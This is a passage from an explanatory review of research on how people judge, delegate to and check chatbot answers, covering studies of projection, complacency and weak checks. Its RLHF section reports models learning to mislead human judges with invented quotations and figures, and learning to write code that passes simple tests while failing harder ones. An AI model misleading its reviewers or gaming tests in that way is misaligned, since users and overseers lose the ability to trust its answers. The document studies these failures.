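A better model can give a user worse results. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may give it all their calculus problems, and get more wrong answers than a user who gives the first model only arithmetic.

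To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how well people's expectations matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) when overconfidence and underconfidence counted equally. When overconfidence counted 99 times as much as underconfidence, it scored worst (0.379), behind even the small model Alpaca (0.392). That difference is slight, the models are old, and the expectations came from the trained predictor, which assumed that a person had seen a single answer. The result is a reason to doubt that people's guesses improve as models do, but it doesn't show that the guesses get much worse.

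### Why human difficulty misleads

People who can solve hard problems can usually solve easier ones, so someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add fractions. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people judge AI the same way, which they call human projection. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to ChatGPT, which was then running GPT-3.5. People got 67% right and ChatGPT 82%, but ChatGPT's mistakes were unrelated to how hard people found the problems.

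Other participants, paid for accuracy, then estimated how likely a human or ChatGPT was to solve each problem. When the human failure rate on a problem was 10 percentage points higher, they lowered their estimate by about 6.5 points for a human and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. They relied on the human failure rate less for ChatGPT, but they still relied on it, even though it didn't help predict ChatGPT's performance. They also lost more confidence in ChatGPT after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

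The same habit can put people off a useful chatbot. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents failed answers from a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were equally useless, but only some were mistakes a person might make. For instance, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or advice on brands of baby food. After seeing the stranger kind of mistake, 39% of parents chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% after the more human kind.

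A newer experiment found less of this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made mistakes on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a 50-cent reward if it succeeded. They bid 27 cents after seeing one error in ten and 21 cents after seeing five. Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams changed bids by only about a cent, which wasn't statistically significant. The errors followed a simple pattern in both cases, so people may tolerate a tool that fails at easy tasks if they can see what it is bad at.

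Human difficulty is also some guide to where a chatbot will be right. *SciPredict* (2026) tested whether models could predict the results of experiments in the natural sciences, and found that they did better on the experiments that people had rated as easier and more feasible to predict. *The Shared Word* (2026) likewise found that models generally did better on Dutch word puzzles that more people solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model, also solved 72.5% of the puzzles on which all three human judgements were wrong. A user who didn't give it the hardest puzzles would have missed most of those right answers.

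Asking a chatbot whether it can do a task doesn't reliably show whether it can. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), researchers asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success, although the Claude models seemed to be improving. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so current chatbots may do better. In *SciPredict*, however, the models' own ratings of difficulty were a worse guide to their accuracy than people's ratings.

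### One chatbot for several subjects

It is natural to form one opinion of how well a chatbot handles grammar, holidays and photographs because it does them all in the same window, unlike separate tools such as a satnav and a calculator. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), an early study using trivia questions, found that people expected an AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than another person's. Without feedback, they also expected the AI to beat them by 3 questions out of 12, compared with 0.8 for another person.

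In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied what happens when one assistant is good at some tasks and bad at others. They had 240 US adults do three kinds of task in random order: spotting grammatical errors, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. In each of the ten rounds per task, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. They also kept estimating the chance that the AI would be right next time. The AI was a script that was right in 30% of the grammar rounds, 60% of the travel rounds and 90% of the picture rounds.

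Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. Those who rated its accuracy 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat starting afresh as the rational response, but that seems too strict, because when the same system does both tasks, success at one is some evidence about the other. That evidence misled participants here because the script's accuracy at grammar was unrelated to its accuracy at travel. A user of a real chatbot doesn't know how closely two skills are related.

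Within each task, people adjusted their estimates of the AI's accuracy in the right direction, but by too little. Suppose someone thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and holds that view as firmly as if they had seen three right answers out of five. After one more wrong answer, the record is three out of six, so their estimate should fall to 50%. Participants moved about half as far as this kind of calculation required, so this person's estimate would fall only to about 55%.

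These beliefs had a large effect on delegation. Biswas and colleagues estimated that going from no faith in the AI to complete faith multiplied the odds of delegating by about seven, while going from no confidence in one's own ability to complete confidence divided them by nearly five. A mistaken impression of the AI from the grammar task could therefore affect whether people let it plan the trip.

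### Relying on AI more as tasks get harder

Several experiments have found that people rely on AI more as tasks get harder, whereas someone who avoids answers they can't judge should rely on it less. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) ran three experiments in which about 1,500 people estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000. After a first guess, participants saw advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or as the average guess of 5,000 people, and could change their answer. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the advice, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

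In the first experiment, people moved further toward the advice on hard photographs, by 0.15 in the simplest analysis and 0.08 with all the controls. In all three experiments, labelling the advice as an algorithm's added almost 0.04 more on hard photographs. Most of the effect of difficulty therefore doesn't depend on the advice coming from an algorithm. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?*, a study of advice in general, also found that people gave advice more weight on difficult tasks. They were less sure of their own estimates on those tasks, but didn't trust the advice more. People may rely on a chatbot for a hard question because they doubt themselves, even if they have no reason to think it is good at hard questions.

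Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that one earlier study found no effect of difficulty on people's preference for algorithms, and another found the opposite of their own result. But evidence on chatbot use supports them. Participants in a study by Yu and colleagues chose to use a chatbot for 38% of the easier tasks and 57% of the harder ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, concludes that people who lack expertise rely on AI more as tasks become more complex, often when they shouldn't.

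Relying more on help with a hard task can be sensible, since doing the task alone would take longer and probably go worse. In the first two crowd experiments, the advice was always correct, so people would have done better to follow it even more closely. But a crowd of 5,000 is far harder to count than a group of 15, so people followed the advice most where it was hardest to check. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. On easy photographs, people gave the good advice more weight than the bad, but the published estimates imply that on hard ones they followed good and bad algorithmic advice about equally.

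### Learning only from the errors one notices

Participants in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues saw the correct answer after every round. Chatbot users usually have to find the correct answer themselves, so they learn most about the chatbot's accuracy on tasks that are easy to check.

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time both when naming half-remembered films and when answering tax questions. A user asks 50 questions of each kind and gets 10 wrong answers of each kind. They notice all 10 wrong film titles but only one wrong tax answer, which an accountant happens to mention. If they assume every other answer was right, they will think the chatbot is right 80% of the time about films and 98% of the time about tax.

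The error rate a user sees is the true error rate multiplied by the share of errors they notice. This can badly distort the choice between working by hand and delegating. In the earlier example of a 30-minute task, a missed error wastes 300 minutes. If the apparent error rate is 2%, delegating without a check seems to take 2 + 0.02 × 300 = 8 minutes on average, but at the true rate of 20% it takes 62 minutes.

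Easy checks help this user learn how reliable the chatbot is on films, but they can also mislead the user about how reliable it is on tax. The user can see all of the chatbot's film mistakes, so it looks worse at films than at tax, and the user may start to trust it more with tax questions, where mistakes do more harm. If the chatbot were nearly perfect on films, the user might instead assume that it must be good at tax as well.

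A more careful user would ignore the tax answers they hadn't checked, which removes the bias but leaves very little evidence. If they properly check five tax answers from a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they have a 33% chance of finding no errors. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after one bad answer also stops learning about it, and won't find out if a later version improves.

Even plentiful feedback doesn't always correct a false belief. Dreyfuss and Raux had people choose between a human and an AI 60 times, and told them each time whether their pick had succeeded. The human did better on easy problems (78% right against the AI's 66%) and the AI did better on hard ones (66% against 23%). At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for both kinds. They seem to have concluded that whoever was better at hard problems must be better at easy ones. When the researchers removed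 the AI's name and other human touches and called it a black box, that share fell to 15%.

### Whether easy checking predicts accuracy

A user with little experience of a task might still be able to guess a chatbot's accuracy from the kind of task. Wei argued in July 2025 that AI will become best at whatever is easy to verify, which he called verifier's law. The reason is a training method called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scored well. This works best when there is an agreed right answer, scoring takes seconds, a computer can score many attempts at once, and the scores closely track quality and can rank better and worse attempts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly argued that November that a model can practise a task if it can start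 again, make many attempts and receive a reward (quoted in Willison, 2025).

If they are right, the answers that are easy to check are also more likely to be correct, which is a second reason to delegate those tasks. Mathematical results from 2026 fit this prediction. A computer can check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in moments, and OpenAI formalised its main result on matrix multiplication in Lean.

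Wei's own evidence is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of them are easy to verify. But researchers prefer benchmarks that are easy to score, so there are few hard-to-score ones to compare them with. Automatic checks may speed up progress, but AI has also improved at work that no simple program can grade. On the professional tasks in GDPval, human experts rated GPT-5's drafts as good as or better than a human's about three times as often as they did GPT-4o's.

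A chatbot that is good at a type of question can still get a particular one wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant detail. The detail did the most damage on the problems the models had rated as easy. Exam questions have definite answers and are easy to score automatically, but people's own questions are usually full of irrelevant details.

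The larger difficulty for a chatbot user is that Wei's argument concerns checks that a computer can run during training. Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes problems that come with their own test, such as code with test cases, from problems that a trainer can score only with an answer key, such as competition mathematics. The key lets a model practise, but a person with a new problem doesn't have one. Keles, a programmer whose writing Wei recommends, adds that even with automatic tests, someone has to decide what to test, and that two people would rarely write the same tests for one system.

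The two kinds of check can therefore come apart, as these examples show.

| | A lay user can check it easily | A lay user can't check it easily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A computer can score it in training** | A completed Sudoku | Whether a standard reference lists two common medicines as interacting |
| **A computer can't easily score it** | A birthday poem for one's sister | Whether to accept a job offer |

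The rule is hard to apply to the medicines. A developer with a pharmacists' reference could score a chatbot on thousands of pairs of drugs, so the chatbot might become very accurate on a question that most users can't check. Users would still need evidence that the developer had done this and that the reference covered their own dose and state of health. Wei's argument gives no reason to expect a good poem, but a user who gets a bad one loses only the few seconds it takes to read.

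Better training may also make the remaining mistakes harder to find. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models check one another's answers to more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers caught fewer of the errors made by stronger models than of those made by weaker ones. They were better at recognising right answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but no better at catching wrong answers. If people check answers as these models do, a check that caught most of an old chatbot's mistakes could miss many of its successor's, and a user who relied on it would overestimate how much the chatbot had improved.

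## How often people check chatbot answers

A user who misjudges a chatbot can still avoid most harm by checking its answer before acting on it. Estimates of how many users do this range from about a fifth to nearly all, depending on what researchers count as a check and whether they ask people about their habits or watch what they do.

### What people say

In May 2025, Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month (*When Should I Trust This?*, 2026). 947 people said they checked answers some of the time, 39 said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

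Warren and colleagues set a low bar for counting someone as sometimes checking. They asked how often people took each of seven steps, one of which was discussing the topic with a friend or relative. When asked whether they often double-checked answers, people averaged 3.41 on a five-point scale, only a little above neutral. They had good reason to check, since 81% remembered getting at least one false or inaccurate answer in the previous 30 days.

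The most common ways to check an answer were looking up more information online, reading the sources the chatbot gave, and seeing what other people had said about the topic online. The least common were comparing several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Asking about confidence takes only a few seconds, so people don't just choose the easiest check. They may not trust a chatbot's assessment of its own answer.

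When Warren and colleagues asked why people checked, 58.5% said they wanted accurate information for themselves and 52.2% wanted to be sure before sharing it with others. Fewer people wanted to test the chatbot (39.8%) or checked because the subject was important or the stakes were high (38.9%). On average, people neither agreed nor disagreed that fact-checking takes too much time.

People also say they check some kinds of answer more than others. In the survey described earlier, Pyae asked frequent chatbot users which kinds of output they always verify. Factual content came first (68.0%), followed by numbers (51.6%), work-related output (47.7%) and creative ideas (36.6%). These figures seem far too high given that only 14 in 1,000 people told Warren and colleagues that they always check. Pyae's wording probably explains part of the gap, because asking which outputs someone always verifies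 implies that they always verify something. Pyae also recruited from technology-oriented online communities, and three-quarters of respondents were in computing or engineering.

*Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria about the extra work people do when an AI system doesn't suit their language, internet connection or other circumstances. Of the respondents, 84.6% said they cross-checked answers with another source, most often Google. The typical respondent used one source.

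Checking was more common among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources (91.5%, compared with 80.8% of the others). It was slightly less common among those who complained of weak signals or slow loading (80.7%, compared with 87.2%). The second difference wasn't statistically significant, but it is plausible, because people also need a connection to check the answer. Oyemike and colleagues recruited mostly through social media, and 95% of their respondents were under 35, so older people and people who are rarely online may behave differently.

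### Health information

A survey about health found much less checking. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey that asked 297 people in several countries where they had looked for health information online in the past year and what they had done with it. Only 12 of the 63 people who had used chatbots (19%) said they had cross-checked the information. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11% and 30%. Of those who used search engines, 49.5% said they had cross-checked what they found, as did 31% of those who used health websites.

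Some of the unchecked answers did no harm because nobody acted on them. Only 30 of the 63 chatbot users said they had followed the health advice they got. At least 18 of those 30 followed it without cross-checking, since only 12 users cross-checked.

The chatbot users may also have had less need to check. Only 27% had asked about medication, compared with 51% of search engine users. A third of the chatbot users had asked about fitness, where a wrong answer often does less harm. A search engine also makes comparison easy because it returns a page of competing sources instead of the one answer a chatbot gives.

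When Yun and Bickmore asked people how they had checked health information, chatbot users mentioned Google searches, established health websites, papers and books, and a podcast. None mentioned a doctor or other health professional, although asking one was the most common way to check information from search engines. The sample is too small to show that people avoid taking a chatbot's answers to their doctor. Chatbots have improved since 2024 and many more people now ask them about health, so the rate of checking may have risen or fallen.

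### What users write back

Conversation records show only what people did inside the chat. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message. (Ahana Biswas is not the Biswas who studied delegation across grammar, travel and pictures.) The pairs came from ShareChat, which contains conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity that users had shared publicly, and WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations from users who agreed to the collection.

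In 368,644 of the pairs, the user responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. A language model sorted these replies into three groups. The examples below are made-up replies to a chatbot that has just said two medicines are safe to take together.

| Label | What the user does | Example reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepting | Carries on without visibly questioning the answer | "How long should I leave between them?" |
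| Checking | Asks for evidence, reasons or confirmation without offering a different answer | "Where does it say that?" |
| Challenging | Disputes the answer, points out an error or proposes a correction | "The leaflet says I shouldn't." |

A reply that both asked for a source and offered a correction counted as challenging. Biswas and Lin call checking and challenging together "scrutiny", and found it in 28.7% of the replies (30.3% in ShareChat and 25.2% in WildChat). A human reviewer agreed with 89% of the checking labels in a sample, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels, so the model probably missed some scrutiny.

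This rate leaves out checks that people made outside the chat. Someone who reads the medicine leaflet, finds that the chatbot was right and asks another question appears to have accepted the answer without checking. If the leaflet contradicts the answer and the user tells the chatbot so, the reply counts as challenging. If they ring a pharmacist and never return to the chat, the exchange isn't in the data. The most popular methods in Warren and colleagues' survey all involve looking beyond the chatbot's answer. Conversation records best capture questioning the chatbot itself, which resembles one of the least popular methods.

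Leaving out answers that received no reply could also make scrutiny look more common than it is. The pairs came from 98,007 conversations, and most conversations presumably end when the user gets an answer and leaves. If each conversation had one more checkable answer that the user didn't question, the rate would fall from 28.7% to about 23%. Including conversations in which the user asked one question and never wrote back would lower it further.

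### Technical help and writing

Users checked or challenged far more answers in some conversations than in others. From the 18,847 conversations with at least five relevant replies, Biswas and Lin selected the most heavily scrutinized tenth, in which users checked or challenged at least 70% of the answers. This group included 14.0% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help and 12.4% of those that began with a search for information, but only 5.2% of those about writing.

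The nearly threefold difference between code and prose may partly reflect which checks leave a record in the conversation, so it doesn't show that people check code that much more often. A programmer who runs a chatbot's code and gets an error message will often paste the message into the chat, which records the failed test. Someone who notices a missing date in a shortened email may simply type it in, because the email is easy to check and correct without returning to the chat. Technical answers may also fail more often, which would lead to more complaints even if people checked both kinds equally.

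Users were also more likely to check an answer if they had checked the previous one in the conversation (21.9% of the time) than if they had accepted it (8.2%). To test whether one check prompted another, Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation. About four-fifths of the difference remained, so most of it came from some conversations containing more checks than others, which could be due to the user, the task or a chatbot that kept making mistakes.

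### What an answer says about itself

If people read answers closely to decide what to check, the wording of an answer should affect their replies. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of answers appealed to an outside authority, such as research or experts, while only 1.33% contained a web address. Their detection method produced some false alarms, and a small manual review suggests that the true share of answers with such appeals is closer to 21%. The saved conversations may also lack links that users saw on screen. Even so, answers often include a phrase such as "experts recommend" without a link to a source.

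Expressions of uncertainty made little difference. When an answer contained one, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting about 4% higher. Hedges such as "may be" are so common that readers may barely notice them. When an answer included a web address, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 73% higher, but the links may not have caused the checks. Chatbots may provide links more often for disputed or fast-changing facts, which people would question anyway.

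Biswas and Lin also tried to predict whether a user's reply would question the chatbot's answer. Predictions based on features of the answer, such as hedges, links and refusals, scored 0.551 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the conversation's opening topic, the type of request and how far the conversation had gone scored 0.592. Neither set of features was a good predictor.

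### Watching people look things up

In their quiz experiment, Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension to record checks made outside the chat. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The page showed a chatbot's answer to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. A button below each answer opened a Google search for the question.

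Yazan and colleagues found that 82 people opened at least one non-AI web page for every one of the six questions, while 63 never opened one. Only 54 looked up some answers and not others. But when everyone was asked afterwards how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. Some of them may have doubted all six answers, or checked some with another AI tool. Still, people seem to think they check more selectively than they do.

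The participants were no more likely to look beyond AI tools when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. They did so somewhat more often when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot, but how often they did so did not differ measurably among the six questions.

People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to look up answers elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people brought to the experiment, but they measured it after the six questions. By then, anyone who had looked up the answers might have found that the chatbot was often wrong, so checking could have caused some of the low trust.

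The experiment also tested whether a friendly chatbot discourages checking. About half the participants saw a warm version, which opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to keep exploring the topic. The rest saw the same information in a neutral style. Warmth had no measurable effect on whether people looked elsewhere, but it roughly doubled their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer. The estimated effect for right answers was almost as large, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. A warm style may therefore make people more likely to agree with an answer whether it is right or wrong. Only seven of the 199 people mentioned the chatbot's tone when explaining their decisions, so most may not have noticed its influence.

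People probably check less in everyday life than the participants did in this study. Participants knew the extension was recording their browsing, had a search button in front of them, and earned money for right answers. Most people who started the survey dropped out after learning about the extension, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious or unusually relaxed about privacy.

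### Complacency

Research on older machines suggests that people check a system less as it proves reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring complacency, describes it as monitoring an automated system less than one should and missing its failures as a result. Studies have generally found complacency more often with highly reliable systems. In one experiment, people detected more failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand.

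In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey explain complacency as a problem of attention. It occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Someone whose machine has worked all morning learns little from each look at it, and may turn to something more urgent, such as a ringing phone. Both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice doesn't overcome it.

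Parasuraman and Manzey also discuss automation bias, in which people make mistakes because they follow an imperfect decision aid. An error of commission is acting on the aid's wrong advice, such as taking two medicines together that a chatbot wrongly called safe. An error of omission is failing to act because the aid didn't flag a problem, such as missing a cancellation fee that a chatbot left out of its summary of a contract. They concluded that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias, so it is doubtful that a standing reminder to check important information would help chatbot users much.

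The comparison with chatbots isn't exact, because a control-room operator's job is to watch the machine, while a chatbot user has to stop what they are doing to search separately. That could make chatbot users even less likely to check, especially if they are busy. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said they would click on a source but probably wouldn't if they were in a rush. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to see whether chatbot users become complacent. Yazan and colleagues found no decline in outside checking over their six questions, but half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, so participants had no reason to come to see it as reliable.

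Checking less can be a sensible response to a better chatbot. As Lijo's earlier example showed, the best check gets much shorter when the AI makes fewer errors. Users become complacent if they check less than this, for example by skipping checks altogether when a short one is still worthwhile. They may not notice that they have gone too far, because the errors they miss don't lower their opinion of the chatbot.

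### Whether people check what is easy, important or doubtful

People could check a chatbot's answers when checking is quick, to save the most effort; when the stakes are high, to avoid the most harm; or when they distrust the answer. These studies offer some evidence on each possibility, but none varied the effort needed to check an answer to see whether that changed how often people checked.

There is little evidence that people check answers most often when checking is easiest. The lower rate of checking among Kenyans and Nigerians with poor internet connections suggests that effort matters somewhat. But about a third of Yazan and colleagues' participants never looked beyond AI tools, even though a search was one click away. Pyae's respondents were more likely to say they always verify facts than creative ideas, although most people can judge an idea faster than they can look up a fact.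 Some respondents may not count deciding whether they like a poem as verification, in which case surveys miss the easiest checks.

People often say they check when the stakes are high. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-play and games. But only 12 of the 63 chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had cross-checked their health information. The surveys covered different people a year apart, so the contrast is only suggestive. One explanation is that health answers are important but hard to check.

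Distrust is the best-supported explanation for why people check, although Pyae found no clear link between trusting a chatbot and checking its answers. People in Kenya and Nigeria who complained of unreliable answers checked more, as did Yazan and colleagues' less trusting participants. This distrust seems to be mostly a general attitude towards chatbots. Doubts about particular answers didn't lead people to check wrong answers more often than right ones, which is to be expected if the two look alike.

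Always checking or never checking wastes effort on some tasks and risks harm on others. In the earlier example of a 30-minute task, suppose that a check takes 10 minutes. If a missed error wastes 60 minutes, always checking takes an average of 4.6 minutes more per task than accepting the answer unchecked. If a missed error wastes 300 minutes, never checking loses an average of 38.6 minutes more per task than checking. With these numbers, never checking is the worse habit unless low-stakes tasks outnumber high-stakes ones by more than eight to one.

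## How well quick checks catch errors

A check protects the user only if wrong answers fail it. The check in the earlier 30-minute task caught 90% of errors and never rejected a right answer. Most real checks do worse, and a quick read-through may be barely safer than not checking.

### What passing a check is worth

Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time on some kind of question, and a user's quick check passes 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 76 right ones and 12 wrong ones pass, so about 86% of the answers that pass are right. That is only about 6 points higher than without the check. A stronger check that passes the same share of right answers but only 10% of wrong ones lets through 76 right answers and 2 wrong ones, so about 97% of the answers that pass are right.

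The calculation is shorter in odds. A chance of 80% is odds of 4 to 1, and passing a check multiplies the odds by the pass rate for right answers divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. The weak check multiplies them by 95/60, or about 1.6, and the strong check by 95/10, or 9.5. If right and wrong answers pass equally often, the user learns nothing from the check. If the weak check passed every right answer, confidence would rise only to 87% instead of 86%.

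The table applies both checks to chatbots of different accuracy.

| Chatbot's accuracy | Right answers among those that pass: weak check | The same: strong check | Right answers among those that fail: weak check | The same: strong check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 61% | 90% | 11% | 5% |
| 80% | 86% | 97% | 33% | 18% |
| 95% | 97% | 99% | 70% | 51% |

When a chatbot is very accurate, most of the answers that fail a weak check are right, so a user who discards them relies on the chatbot too little. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) found a similar problem with Jev, an automated checker that could accept an AI agent's work or send it back for revision. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, Jev raised the success rate of a weaker model, GPT-5.4 mini, from 60.0% to 66.4%, but lowered that of the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol from 87.9% to 81.1%. The other four models also did worse with Jev. In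 one task, it rejected a spreadsheet because of cells that GPT-6.1 Sol had left blank on purpose.

A weak check can make using the chatbot slower than working by hand, even if the check takes no time. In the 30-minute task, suppose a missed error wastes 300 minutes and the user redoes by hand anything that fails the check. With an instant weak check, the user spends an average of 41.6 minutes per task, compared with 30 minutes by hand, because 12% of the finished work still contains an error. With the strong check, the average is 29.6 minutes even if each check takes 15 minutes.

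Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but only if their errors are independent. An answer that passes five independent weak checks is right about 97% of the time, although about a quarter of right answers would fail at least one of the five. Reading the same answer five times doesn't count as five independent checks, because a reader who misses an error once will probably miss it again. Asking a second chatbot may not be an independent check either. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions.

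### How often people accept wrong answers

Researchers estimate these pass rates by showing people answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues did this in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), using answers from models up to the 2023 version of GPT-4. The participants, mostly non-experts, marked each answer as correct, incorrect or a non-answer, or said they were unsure. The questions covered addition, anagrams, geography, science and rearranging information, such as adjusting a conference timetable.

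People reliably caught wrong answers only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams. Anyone can check an anagram answer by seeing whether it is a real word with the right letters. But one geography question asked for the largest city within 98 km of Altea, Spain. A wrong answer is still the name of a city, and most people have nothing to compare it with.

According to Futurism, participants misjudged between 10% and 40% of the answers. This range includes right answers that people rejected, so it isn't the rate at which people accepted wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that people didn't reject more answers as the questions got harder, although the models made more errors and people could tell which questions were hard.

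Earlier models often failed obviously, by ignoring the question or producing something that wasn't an answer. Later models gave plausible wrong answers instead, and GPT-4 almost never avoided a question. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* attributes such answers partly to how developers test models. When a test counts only right answers, a model has a better chance of scoring a point by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

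*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make a model's wrong answers harder to catch. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. If raters approve some wrong answers, the training rewards the model for whatever made those answers convincing.

Wen and colleagues compared the same models before and after RLHF in two experiments, using 250 questions for each kind of task. In one experiment, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged answers to questions about a long passage. Each question had two options, and the model argued for one of them. The judges had three minutes, while reading the whole passage would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was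 correct, and they could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage questions, trained on ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely became more accurate, but people approved more of their answers. After the first kind of training, judges misjudged 58.5% of the answers to the passage questions, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. People put in no less effort after RLHF. The passage judges used the full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests.

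The models were small and are now old. In the programming experiment, Wen and colleagues replaced human ratings with a reward for passing the two simplest tests available, because they had noticed that people usually tried only two or three simple tests per program. The model learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. When they rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This supports the earlier argument that training works best where a computer can score the answer properly.

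People have also struggled to catch errors in text from a newer model. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 24 people, mostly professionals, $70 an hour to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to reasoning questions. Seven of the answers contained a planted error. Participants accepted right answers 71 to 81% of the time, depending on the answer's length, but rejected wrong ones only 25 to 54% of the time.

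Readers did best with answers of medium length. If a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user finds no fault in a medium-length answer, their confidence in it should rise to about 88%. For a short answer, it would stay at about 79%, so reading it to check for errors would be useless. This difference may come from the questions rather than the length, because each length had only two or three wrong answers. The low overall rate of catching errors is more striking, because Friedman and colleagues had reversed the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact, so a reader could have caught the error by noticing that the conclusion didn't follow.

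People have some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), human judges moved towards a model's guess after talking to the model, but less strongly when the guess was wrong. But the study found no evidence that the judges ended up more accurate than the model alone.

### Why wrong answers pass

A chatbot learns spelling and grammar from patterns that occur throughout its training text, but it can learn a particular person's birthday only if the text includes it. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* uses this example to explain how a model can spell perfectly and still invent a date. A reader who trusts an answer because it is well written is therefore judging it by what the model is most likely to get right. One person interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) said they could sometimes spot ChatGPT's errors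 because "that was a weird way to say it", but this check catches only errors that come with odd phrasing.

Details can also make a false answer more convincing. In one example from Wen and colleagues, a question asked how redirecting money would affect open-access journals. Before RLHF, the model defended the wrong option with a vague argument about publishers' savings. Afterwards, it defended the same option with invented quotations, named researchers and figures in billions of dollars. The judge agreed, citing the statistics. The judge could have checked the answer against the passage, but that would have taken time, and the models also supported wrong answers with selectively chosen real excerpts.

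RLHF also removed some of the faults that people look for first. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, but afterward it argued consistently. In the programming experiment, judges often scanned for common slips, such as code that reads past the end of a list. After RLHF, the model made fewer of these slips and wrote more tangled programs, so judges had to rely on their few simple tests instead of following the logic.

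A wrong answer is especially likely to pass if the user already believes it. In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI system. When the AI was wrong, they spent less time on the question (63 seconds, against 71 when it was right), asked fewer follow-up questions and felt slightly more confident. The paper suggests that their own intuitions about these questions may have been wrong too.

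According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), people easily catch obvious fabrications but miss plausible fake citations and mistakes in mostly correct summaries. Since they rarely learn of the errors they miss, they may overestimate how well they check.

### Checking and still getting it wrong

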